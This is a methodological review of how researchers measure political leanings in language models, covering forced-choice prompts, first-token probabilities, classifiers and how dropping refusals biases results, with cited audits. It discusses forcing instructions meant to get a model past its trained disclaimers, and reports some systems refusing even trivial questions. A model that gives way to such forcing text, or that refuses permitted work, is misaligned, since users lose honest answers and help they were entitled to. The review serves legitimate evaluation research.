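Some researchers defend forcing a choice as a way to get past a disclaimer the model was trained to give. In a 2023 study quoted by Röttger and colleagues, Ghafouri and colleagues wrote that their prompt gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". On this view, a model picks up political leanings from the text it learns from, and later training teaches it to decline without removing those leanings. They could then affect tasks that don't call for an opinion, such as summarising a news story, or surface when a business changes the model's default behaviour. The replies that combined a disclaimer with a one-sided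 argument support this view.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model would not pick a side by default, researchers cannot draw conclusions about it from the side it picks under instruction. Declining to choose is also a product of training, and it is what users see. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related objection in *Does ChatGPT Have a Liberal Bias?* (2023), after putting the questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand. People rarely talk to a chatbot in forced multiple choice, so they may never encounter a bias that appears only in that format. The imaginary coin in OpenAI's rules strengthens the objection because it lets a model comply with a forcing instruction by choosing arbitrarily.

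The objection about users is strong when researchers want to know what ChatGPT tells people about abortion. It matters less when they want to know whether a model would slant a summary, because a model that declines to give opinions by default could still slant one. But a forced answer is only indirect evidence of slanted summaries, and researchers worried about them can test the summaries themselves.

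Researchers can test whether a forced answer reflects an existing leaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they ask a model Pew's question 1,000 times without a forcing instruction. It gives 900 non-answers and picks an option 100 times: A 20 times, B 50, C 20 and D 10. If forcing only removes the non-answers, the forced replies should split in the same proportions, with B at about 50%. If B falls to 25% and C rises to 45%, the instruction has changed which option the model picks as well as how often it picks one. With only 100 free choices, B's 50% could be off by about 10 points either way, so a small difference could be due to chance.

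Matching proportions in the forced and unforced replies would not prove that the model has a leaning, because a preference for the second position or the letter B would affect both. The comparison is also impossible for a model that never chooses an option unless forced, and half of the models that Röttger and colleagues tested gave at most one valid answer without forcing. Other comparisons can help in these cases.

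| Comparison | Expected if forcing reveals a leaning | Expected if forcing creates the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with and without the forcing instruction | Similar proportions | Different proportions |
| Several wordings of the forcing instruction | The same side each time | The side changes with the wording |
| Reordered options and negated statements | The same side of the issue | The same position, label or "agree" |
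| Many runs of one prompt | One side clearly ahead | Close to an even split |
| One-sided arguments in unforced replies | They favour the forced answer | They favour neither side consistently, or the other side |
| Ordinary writing on the issue | It leans the same way | It is neutral or leans the other way |

No single row is decisive, but the case for a leaning is much stronger when several rows agree.

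Röttger and colleagues found that, across the ten multiple-choice wordings, Mistral never contradicted itself on 48 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 never did on 39. That is more consistency than random choice would produce. But Mistral agreed with one statement under all ten multiple-choice wordings and disagreed with it in all ten free-text versions. Claims about a hidden leaning therefore need answers that stay the same when the format changes, and for roughly a third of the statements, these two models' answers did not.

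### Wording the instruction

The instruction "Answer only with the label" discourages the model from declining and prevents it from explaining its answer, and either effect could change the result. In tests by Won and colleagues, allowing DeepSeek V4 Flash to reason made it far more likely to choose the same side when the options swapped places. The instruction also leaves no room for a reservation, such as Sonnet 4.5's remark that its choice was arbitrary.

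A researcher can separate these effects by giving Pew's question three different endings:

- no instruction after the options
- "Answer only with the label."
- "Explain your reasoning, then give the label of one answer."

The version without an instruction shows how often the model picks an option without being told to. Comparing the other two shows whether the ban on explanation changes the results. Researchers should give every model in a comparison the same three versions and publish the exact wording, which several of the twelve early studies did not do.

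Plain wording is also better. Claims that someone will come to harm made the Llama 2 models less compliant, and they give the model something besides abortion to respond to. If a model still declines after a plain instruction, the researcher should record a non-answer.

Repeating a question until the model answers can hide how often it declined. In a 2024 test of 24 models, Rozado asked each question up to ten times until a valid answer appeared, and picked an answer at random if none did. If a model declines in 90% of runs, independently each time, the chance that it declines ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On a 62-statement test, the model would then answer about 40 statements, and the other 22 or so would get random answers. The final score would not show that the model had declined nine times out of ten. Researchers who repeat questions should report the share of valid answers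 on the first attempt beside the final result.

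## Reading the reply: probabilities, written labels and free text

There are four common ways to turn a model's output into a recorded answer, and the same model can give different answers to Pew's abortion question depending on which one the researcher uses.

### Four ways to obtain an answer

The quickest way to get a model's answer is to read its first-token probabilities, which show how likely the reply is to begin with A, B, C or D. This doesn't require generating any text.

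The researcher can also let the model reply and have a program look for a label in the text. Some software blocks every token that would not fit a permitted answer, so the reply always contains a label.

A third way is to let the model reason before it picks a label. The program then has to find the final label and ignore any labels the model mentions while reasoning.

Finally, the model can answer in free text, with or without seeing the options. A person or a second model, called a classifier, then decides which option the text supports, if any.

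| Method | Cost | Randomness | Typical failure | Closed commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | One short computation | None, since one pass gives every probability | Misses refusals and openings such as "Sure" | Often unavailable |
| Written label | A few tokens per run | The label can change between runs | The program finds no label, or the wrong one | Possible |
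| Reasoning, then a label | Often hundreds of tokens per run | The reasoning and the label can both change | The model skips the reasoning, or uses up its token limit and returns nothing | Possible |
| Free text, then classification | A paragraph per run, plus the classifier | The text can change, and so can the classification | The classifier reads a stance into a balanced reply | Possible |

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If we assume a 60-token prompt and 5-token replies, a thousand replies would cost about 70 cents, and an assumed 500 tokens of reasoning per reply would raise that to about $20. Asking the question in several orders and wordings multiplies the cost.

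Setting the temperature to zero makes written labels look more stable than they are. *Navigating the digital spectrum* varied the temperature for four Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models answering the Political Compass Test. At low temperatures each answer was more clear-cut, but small changes to the prompt moved the scores more, and the total variation stayed roughly the same. Some models do not offer the setting, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to Won and colleagues.

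### What closed models allow

First-token scoring suits models that researchers can download, because they can then read every probability. Companies that sell access to closed models often withhold these probabilities. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error that GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". (A logprob is the logarithm of a token's probability.) A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

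In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user partly got around this by turning reasoning off. Both models then returned probabilities, but stopped when the user enforced a fixed answer format. OpenAI now lists GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna as reasoning models, so researchers should check whether each one returns probabilities before planning a study around it. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* describes one user's similar experience with Google's models, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not.

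If a closed model's probabilities are not available, the researcher can estimate them by running the prompt many times and counting the replies. This costs more, but the count includes refusals.

### How first-token scoring forbids refusal

The probabilities of the permitted labels rarely add up to exactly one, because the model gives some probability to other openings. Researchers usually rescale the labels so that they do:

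share of option *i* = *p*ᵢ / (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the first-token probabilities of the *k* permitted labels. The formula discards everything else the model might have written, including refusals. The table applies it to two invented models answering the two-option abortion question, where A is "legal" and B is "illegal".

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.02 | 0.66 |
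| Probability of B | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Words that open a refusal | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| A after rescaling | 67% | 67% |
| B after rescaling | 33% | 33% |

Model 1 would decline 97 times out of 100 and Model 2 almost never, yet both seem to favour legal abortion by two to one. The scoring excluded refusals even though the prompt didn't forbid them, and a reader who sees only the percentages can't tell. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B would also reverse Model 1's apparent preference.

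The remedy is to report the probability left outside the options:

outside probability = 1 − (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ)

It is 0.97 for Model 1 and 0.01 for Model 2. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) similarly adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the top five tokens. It flags any case where the sum is below 0.90 and leaves it out of analyses that need the full distribution. In an opinion survey, this would remove the questions that the model declines to answer, so the researcher should also list those questions.

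Other recent studies still rescale. *Navigating the digital spectrum* computes its main scores from the four permitted labels alone, so those scores cannot show whether leaving out refusals affected the results. The effect may have been small, because a search for refusal phrases in a separate chat test found them in only 0.04% of the replies it covered, all written under one assigned political persona.

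*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) also calculates a leftover probability, but defines it as whatever the 20 most likely first tokens don't account for. The study keeps the valid letters among those 20, uses the leftover to estimate the probability of any missing option, and then rescales. A refusal's first word, such as "I", would normally be among the 20, so the study discards its probability. For Model 1, the leftover could be close to zero even though the outside probability is 97%.

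A high probability on tokens outside the answer options does not always mean refusal. "Sure" may come before an answer, and "I" may begin "I would choose B". The researcher should look at which tokens hold the probability and generate some full replies. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) found that first-token probabilities clearly separated stock replies from others, even with only the top 20 tokens from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

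The scoring can also make the opposite error. It would count a refusal that begins "A single letter would misrepresent my view" as a vote for legal abortion, because the first token is "A". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* had a similar problem with numbers, because some models write "20" as "2" and then "0". It counted "2" as an answer only if the reply ended there, and the same check works for letters.

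### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether a model's first token predicts what it goes on to write. They put 414 OpinionQA questions on public issues to six models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral. They asked each model every question with the options in ten random orders. The options included "Refused", and they counted its letter like any other in the scoring.

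For Llama 2 7B, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases, compared with 13.3% for the largest Llama 2. Much of the 7B model's mismatch came from refusals, which made up as many as 51.4% of its replies, but a considerable share of the mismatch remained when it did answer. It might open with "Sure!" and then name a letter other than the one with the highest first-token probability. Listing an opt-out option therefore does not fix first-token scoring, because a model can decline in a sentence without using that option's letter.

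Stricter forcing instructions reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not remove it. Showing the model a sample answer often increased it. The sample is meant to teach the format, but it can also influence which option is recorded. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", first-token scoring gave C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% when the model was told to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

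In the follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared how steady each kind of answer was when the options changed places. They tested four models on factual exam questions and measured the variation as unnormalised entropy, so an even split between two options scores 1 and a steadier answer scores lower.

| Model | First token and text disagree | Entropy of first-token answers | Entropy of text answers |
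|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Text answers were clearly steadier for every model except Mistral, whose first tokens usually matched its text. Spelling mistakes also affected text answers less. For the two models whose first tokens and text disagreed more than 50% of the time, text answers were less biased towards particular letters than first-token answers, even when the latter were corrected with Zheng, Zhou and colleagues' method.

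Some of that steadiness may come from refusals, since a model that declines to answer whatever the order of the options is perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in an exam category on moral scenarios, so it showed no letter bias there, yet first-token scoring recorded an answer to each question. But Gemma rarely replied outside the options, so refusals can't explain its improvement.

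All these models are more than two years old. Newer ones follow format instructions better, so the mismatch between their first-token choices and written replies is probably smaller. Researchers can easily check this by generating replies to a sample of questions and reporting how often they match the first-token choice.

### Eight methods compared

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of methods. The researchers gave ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families descriptions of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answer. The surveys covered the 2016 American presidential vote, the German elections of 2017 and 2025, and seven questions from a 2021 Pew poll on social change. The researchers used eight methods of obtaining an answer and generated 32 million simulated answers in total.

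Three methods used token probabilities: the unrestricted first token, the first token with all vocabulary except the answer options blocked, and the first token after the words "My answer is". Another three restricted the model's written reply to a single option, reasoning followed by an option, or a percentage for every option. The last two let the model write freely and then had the same model classify its text.

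One test was whether a method gave the same answer when the options appeared in reverse order or as letters instead of full text. The table shows this agreement as Fleiss's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two sets of answers. A value of 1 again means perfect agreement.

| Method | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
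| First token, other words blocked | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One permitted option | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then one permitted option | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Stated percentages | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Free text, classified into one option | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Free text, classified into percentages | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Having the model write out a permitted option also predicted individuals' answers better than using first-token probabilities. In Ahnert and colleagues' regressions, it raised F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, by 0.02 to 0.03 on the American surveys and by at least 0.12 on the German ones. Percentages stated by the model matched the spread of answers within groups, such as women or residents of one state, well on three of the four surveys. Free text took far more computing time without doing better overall. Ahnert and colleagues advise against token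 probabilities and suggest first trying to have the model write out a permitted option. Kreutner and colleagues repeat this advice for their survey software.

Researchers who want a model's own stance can adopt only part of this advice. The study scored methods by how well they predicted people's answers. A model playing a Texan voter has little reason to decline, but a model asked for its own view on abortion may have one. Restricted writing then has the same flaw as rescaling, because the software blocks the refusal and the model has to produce a label. Even the free-text methods forced a choice at the last step, because the classifier could return only the listed options. The stability results are more likely to apply, since they do not depend on matching people's answers.

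A researcher can keep the restricted format and still record refusals by adding "no answer" to the values the software permits. This changes the question slightly, as any opt-out option does.

### Reasoning before the label

Ahnert and colleagues also ran two Qwen 3 models with reasoning turned on. Reasoning did not consistently bring the answers closer to those of human groups, and sometimes it made the match worse. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) reports better matches to individuals' survey answers, but from models trained for this task by rewarding answers that matched the real person's. The two results are compatible, because reasoning can help a model that has learned to use it for predicting opinions, and this is little evidence of how it affects a standard chatbot asked for its own.

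*Navigating the digital spectrum* compared the answers of Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning on matching prompts, both with and without assigned personas. With reasoning, the typical spread of scores across prompts fell to 56% of its size without reasoning on the social axis, and to 85% on the economic axis. The average economic score also moved 0.33 points to the left on the 20-point scale. The two modes used different temperatures and token limits, which may account for some of these changes.

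A model may not reason even when reasoning is turned on. In tests by Won and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort reasoned on only 17.6% of the Korean dilemmas, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 83.1%. When they gave Opus the same dilemmas in English, it reasoned on 562 of 720 prompts, compared with 150 of 717 in a matching Korean run. Differences between its answers in the two languages could therefore partly reflect how often it reasoned. DeepSeek V4 Flash returned an empty reply unless it had tokens to reason with.

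How a model is accessed can also affect whether it refuses. Opus refused to give a letter in 74 of 720 runs through Anthropic's direct interface, but never through Anthropic's subscription software. In one refusal, it replied that a single letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation. Adding a system prompt like those coding assistants use also removed the refusals, which suggests that the software's hidden instructions may do the same. Won and colleagues warn that a program searching such a refusal for a letter can extract an A or B that the model never chose.

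*PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that would shift power, turned reasoning off for its main runs on the grounds that researchers usually measure bias in responses made without deliberation. It also notes that many models reason by default when people use them, and that reasoning could change how often they refuse. Studies of opinion face the same choice. If a study makes a claim about what users see, it should use the reasoning setting users have and report the share of runs in which the model actually reasoned.

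### Checking a classifier against human coders

Simple programs are often unreliable at reading written replies. Wang, Ma and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand and compared several automated methods of reading replies on a held-out fifth of them.

| Method | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Searching for a letter and a full stop | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, with instructions only | 35% |
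| Mistral 7B, shown four examples | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on 80 labelled replies | about 97% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

Searching for an option letter matched the human label for 25.3% of Llama 2 7B's replies and 72.3% of Llama 2 13B's, so an error rate measured on one model can't be assumed to apply to another. A current model would probably label the replies much more accurately than a Mistral 7B that hasn't been trained for the task, but the researcher still has to demonstrate that accuracy.

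A classifier that is accurate on one set of questions can also be less accurate on another. In *Look at the Text*, a classifier trained on replies to opinion questions matched at least 99% of the human labels on exam questions in their original form. When the questions also listed "Refuse", "I don't know" and "No correct answer", its accuracy on Llama 2's replies fell to 87.5%. This drop is a concern for studies of contested policy, where non-answers are the most important labels.

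*Navigating the digital spectrum* tested having the model write a reply and then pick the label for it. When the reply stated a clear position, the label agreed with the reply in 95.0% of cases, but in only 75.3% for the smallest model. The test excluded replies without a clear position, which are the hardest to classify.

Overall agreement can hide a serious error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people read 200 replies about abortion and find that 160 support legal abortion, 20 oppose it and 20 are non-answers. The classifier gets every stance right but labels all 20 non-answers "legal". It agrees with the people on 180 of the 200 replies, or 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

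κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The people used "legal" for 80% of replies and the classifier for 90%, so by chance they would both say "legal" 72% of the time. They would both say "illegal" 1% of the time, for a total chance agreement of 73%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.63, compared with a raw agreement of 90%. Only a count for each label shows that the classifier missed every non-answer and labelled them all "legal".

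A sound check takes these steps:

1. Draw replies at random from every model, and add extra non-answers if they are rare. With 100 replies and 95% agreement, the true figure could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.
2. Have two people label them separately, without knowing which model wrote which reply. Report how well they agree before they discuss their differences. Wang, Ma and colleagues had a second person review the first one's labels, which catches slips but doesn't measure how hard the task is.
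3. Allow labels for "no position" and "unclear", both for the people and for the classifier.
4. Compare the classifier with the labels the two people settled on. Report agreement, kappa and the share of each label that it found, separately for each model.
5. Count how many errors favour each side. Ten errors that all turn neutral replies into "legal" distort the result more than twenty that cancel out.
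6. Save the full replies, so that others can classify them again.

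## Counting refusals instead of dropping them

Some replies will be labeled "non-answer". Many studies leave those replies out and report percentages of the rest. Leaving them out does no harm if the model declines at random, but models decline more on some topics and with some users, so the percentages may describe only the questions and users that got an answer.

### How dropping non-answers biases a result

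Suppose a model would pick "legal" in 60 of 100 runs and "illegal" in 40 if it always chose, but it declines in half of the runs where it would have picked "illegal". A researcher then sees 60 "legal" answers, 20 "illegal" answers and 20 non-answers. If the researcher drops the non-answers, "legal" gets 60 out of 80, or 75%, which is 15 percentage points too high, and nobody could detect the error from the remaining 80 answers alone.

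Dropping refusals can also change which topics a score covers. If a questionnaire has ten items on taxes and ten on abortion, and the model answers only the tax items, its overall score is a score on taxes. Dropping refusals also distorts comparisons between models. In the Brookings quizzes, it would remove Gemini from the comparison and score Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fewer questions than its competitors.

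A model may also answer conservative users and refuse liberal ones, or the reverse. If refusals are dropped, its average reflects only the answers it gives to one group.

A non-answer is also a result, because it is what the user received. Researchers therefore need to report both how often the model answers and which option it picks when it does.

### The lowest and highest possible share

Even without knowing what a model would have picked instead of declining, a researcher can work out the limits:

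lowest share = *a* / *n*

highest share = (*a* + *m*) / *n*

Here *a* is the number of replies that picked a given side, *m* is the number of non-answers and *n* is the number of all replies. That side's share is lowest if every non-answer would have gone against it and highest if every one would have gone to it. In the invented example, the limits for "legal" are 60% and 80%. The true figure is 60%, the lower limit, because all the missing answers were "illegal".

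The distance between the limits is *m* / *n*, the share of non-answers. If a model declines 10% of the time, the range is 10 points, which is often narrow enough to be useful. If it declines 60% of the time, the range is usually too wide to be useful. If a side's lowest possible share is above 50%, it has a majority however the missing answers would have split.

These limits are for how often the model would pick "legal" if it always chose an option. The lower limit is the share of replies in which it did pick "legal", which is known exactly. The limits don't account for sampling error, so a small test also needs a margin of error.

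### Two models and 479 elections

An election test from October 2026 shows how much the choice of denominator matters. The research group Convovo ran it with Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) describes the method and calculates the main figures from Convovo's published data.

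On October 21, Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 about 479 races for Congress and state governor. It used the companies' APIs, which let other software use a model, and left web search on. The prompt named the race but listed no candidates, so it was not strictly a forced-choice question. It did tell the model to name one candidate and not to hedge or set out both sides without deciding. Convovo asked each model about every race three times. It coded each reply from its opening words, and people judged the unclear ones.

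| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Picked the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Picked an independent or other candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| All replies | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Favoured party's share of two-party picks | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| Favoured party's lowest share of all replies | 75.3% | 66.2% |
| Favoured party's highest share of all replies | 97.1% | 92.3% |

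News coverage used the two-party shares. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) presents Grok's figure as a share of races, and the headline gives no indication that Grok refused in 26% of its replies.

Each model would still favor the same party if every refusal had been a pick for the other one. GPT would have named a Democrat in 75% of its replies, and Grok a Republican in 66%. Grok's Democratic share could be at most 32%, even if all 375 refusals had become Democratic picks, so GPT's would be at least 43 points higher, compared with 89 points in the two-party shares. The near-unanimity is less certain, because GPT's 97% holds for all replies only if its refusals would have split much as its answers did.

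Convovo published every reply, so other researchers could narrow these ranges. If a model named the Democrat twice in a race and refused once, it would probably have named the Democrat all three times if it had always answered. Researchers can't make this inference for races where the model refused all three times.

Convovo also recorded the candidate named most often in each race as the single result, leaving out replies that named no one. A race counted as refused only if all three replies were refusals. This rule makes refusals look rarer than they are. If a model declined 80% of the time, independently in each run, it would refuse all three times in about 51% of races (0.8³), and the other 49% would count as answered.

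### What changed without search, and in the apps

In a follow-up, Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties. According to 林, Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. This was a large increase for Grok, which refused 375 times in the main test and so could have refused all three times in at most 125 races. GPT refused 313 times in the main test, which allows at most 104 such races, so 43 might be a rise or a fall.

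This version changed both the search setting and the prompt, so the result does not show which made Grok decline. Convovo also ran the original wording without search, the comparison needed to separate the two. Begeek reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access, and suggests that Grok's searches and sources strongly influence its recommendations.

The refusals support only part of that explanation. They suggest that searching affects whether Grok answers, but they don't show which side it would take without searching. At least 1,323 of its 1,437 replies in the follow-up were refusals, so the lower and upper limits on its Republican share are at least 92 percentage points apart. Without search, Grok could lean towards Republicans as much as it does with search, or not at all.

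Convovo found that the ChatGPT and Grok consumer apps, by contrast, declined the same question, and OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that the API test does not represent the experience of using ChatGPT. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field audit held just before the November elections, 160 American users asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts. Two judge models found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement.

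The API results are still relevant to products that other companies build on these models. But it is hard to tell what the test measured for Grok, because each request contained about 1,240 tokens that Convovo had not written and could not see or remove. If these were instructions from xAI, they may have affected both the picks and the refusals.

### An audit with randomly assigned users

Convovo's prompt gave the models no information about the voter. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether an assistant's refusals depend on who is asking. Its scripted users differed only in the political views they revealed, which Timoneda assigned at random. The design resembles studies that send employers identical job applications under different names.

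The experiment had 7,500 conversations, 50 for each combination of system, topic and type of user. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. On abortion, the user was strongly or moderately conservative, undecided, or moderately or strongly liberal. In a sixth version, the user asked the question without revealing anything first.

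The other users chatted for seven turns and stated their views along the way. They then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, whatever the reply. Each system gave 150 replies to each type of user.

Timoneda defines refusal broadly, as any reply in which the system gives no view of its own. This includes deflecting the question and describing both sides, as well as openly declining. A balanced reply counts as a position only if the system presents it as its own view, as in "I think both sides have real merit". That sentence is close to a neutral summary, so some replies are bound to be hard to classify. The two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed in 93.9% of cases.

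The number of refusals depends heavily on how a study defines refusal. Röttger and colleagues read 100 non-answers and found only 6 refusals by their narrower definition, but Timoneda's definition would cover most of the 100. Refusal rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both count the same kinds of reply as refusals.

The table shows the abortion results. Positions run from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and the last column leaves out refusals.

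| System | Refused when the user revealed nothing | Refused overall | Who was refused more | Lowest and highest average position, by type of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | Conservatives | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | Conservatives | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | Conservatives | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | No clear difference | 0.07 and 4.05 |
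| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | Everyone except strong conservatives | Moderate overall |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | No difference | No positions taken |

A conventional test that asked the plain question and dropped refusals would have produced no results for four of the six systems and almost none for Grok. Most of them took positions more often once the user had revealed a view, although the longer conversation may explain part of the increase.

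Claude took a position in 48 of 139 replies to strongly conservative users, or 35%, but in only about 3% of its replies to everyone else. Nearly three-quarters of its positions came in replies to strong conservatives, so an average of those positions mostly describes what Claude tells them. Timoneda treats this difference as unequal treatment by political identity. It may instead reflect that these users' statements invited a correction. Claude always replied to the last statement before the test question by arguing for exceptions such as rape and ectopic pregnancy, and it may have kept defending them when the user asked for a direct answer.

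Even Timoneda's audit dropped 11 of Claude's 150 replies to strong conservatives, because the judges disagreed on them. Claude took a position in 32% of the 150 replies if all 11 are counted as refusals and 39% if all 11 are counted as positions, so leaving them out made little difference here.

Mistral's refusal rate rose by about 6 points with each step towards the conservative end, or roughly 24 points between the two extremes, while Claude's moved in the opposite direction. For GPT and DeepSeek, the difference between the extremes was about 12 points.

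The topic affected refusal rates even more than the user did. Claude refused 92% of the time on abortion and 96% on Catalan independence, but at most 1% on climate change, Nazism and pizza. Timoneda concludes that the systems hold back on politics because of policy, not because they are unable to adapt, since all six adapted to the user's taste in pizza. That conclusion is less clear for Mistral, which refused to take a position in 58% of its replies about pizza.

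The climate results show a bias that dropping refusals would hide. Gemma took a position in only 52% and 58% of its replies to the two types of climate sceptic, compared with at least 96% for other users. When it did answer strong sceptics, its average was 9.47 on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. Without the refusals, Gemma would appear to give everyone nearly the same answer.

A model that refuses a direct question may still have expressed an opinion earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek refused most of the direct questions about abortion, but its replies to the users' earlier statements had already moved towards each user's side. Its replies to the last statement averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

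### Why scoring refusals at the midpoint does not help

Some researchers keep refusals in the data and score each one at the middle of the scale. This treats declining to judge as if it were a moderate opinion. If *r* is the share of refusals, the average on Timoneda's scale becomes:

average = 5*r* + (1 − *r*) × average position when the system answers

Timoneda set 4 to 6 as the neutral range for abortion. When a system refuses 80% of the time, the formula gives 4 if all its other answers are 0, and 6 if they are all 10. Any system that refuses at least that often therefore scores as neutral, whatever its other answers are. Claude, Grok and Gemma all refused more than 80% of the time on abortion, and DeepSeek and Mistral came close.

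Scoring refusals at 5 can also hide a change between versions of a model. Timoneda compared Grok 4.3 with conversations saved from Grok 3 in February 2026. With refusals scored this way, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. Grok 3 had mostly answered liberals, and only when pressed a second time. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 had, and it no longer gave liberals the answers they favoured. Only one judge scored this comparison, and Timoneda had not preregistered it, but these differences are far larger than the 0.38 points between the averages.

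### Limits for selective answering

Timoneda also measured how far a system's position moved when the user was one step more liberal. This slope uses only the replies that took a position, so selective refusal can distort it the same way it distorts a percentage.

Timoneda tested the worst case by giving every refusal the score, either 0 or 10, that would lower the slope most, and then repeated the test with the scores that would raise it most.

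| System | Slope among answers | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.53 | −2.04 | 2.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.43 | −2.17 | 2.57 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.73 | −2.27 | 2.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.30 | −2.55 | 2.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | −3.00 | 3.00 |

Gemma's limits are the widest the scale allows. The user types are coded as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The steepest possible line comes from giving every liberal a 10 and every conservative a 0, which makes the slope (1 × 10 + 2 × 10) / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 3. The limits for the other systems that mostly refused are not much narrower. Only GPT's slope on abortion is certain to be positive, because GPT refused so rarely.

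Narrowing the range requires an assumption. The economist David Lee's 2009 method assumes that selection works in one direction. Here, that means either every user who would get an answer when presented as a liberal would also get one when presented as a conservative, or the reverse holds for every user.

In an invented example, a system answers 35 of 100 conservatives and 5 of 100 liberals, and the liberals' answers average 6. Of the 35 answers to conservatives, 10 score 2, 15 score 5 and 10 score 8. They average 5, so liberals seem to get answers 1 point higher. But on Lee's assumption, only about 5 of the 35 conservatives would also have got an answer as liberals, and a fair comparison would use just those 5. Nobody knows which 5 they are. The true difference could be anything from liberals scoring 4 points higher, if those 5 are the lowest-scoring conservatives (average 2), to liberals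 scoring 2 points lower, if they are the highest-scoring (average 8), and that range includes zero.

In Timoneda's data, the finding that positions moved towards the user held under this test except for Claude on abortion and Grok on Catalan independence. In those two cases, the system answered some types of user much more than others. The other results depend on Lee's assumption, which could fail if a system declines to answer some people only when they are liberal and others only when they are conservative. This assumption is still weaker than the one required to drop refusals.

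### Refusals that depend on a persona

Surveys that ask a model to play different people have the same problem. In the revised version of *Behavioral Coherence*, a study that Sharma, Mampally and colleagues first posted in December 2025, six models filled in a 20-item questionnaire about the stigma women feel after an abortion. Each model answered three times as each of 627 invented women, whose mix of age, education, race and religion matched the questionnaire's original sample.

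Only Llama 3.1 8B refused the questionnaire repeatedly. It refused at least once for 107 of the women (17%) and all three times for 17 of them. Refusals were more common for women aged 15 to 18, those with less than a high-school education, the very religious, and those whose race or ethnicity was "Other". A persona can belong to several of these groups, so a higher rate in one group does not show which trait led to the refusals.

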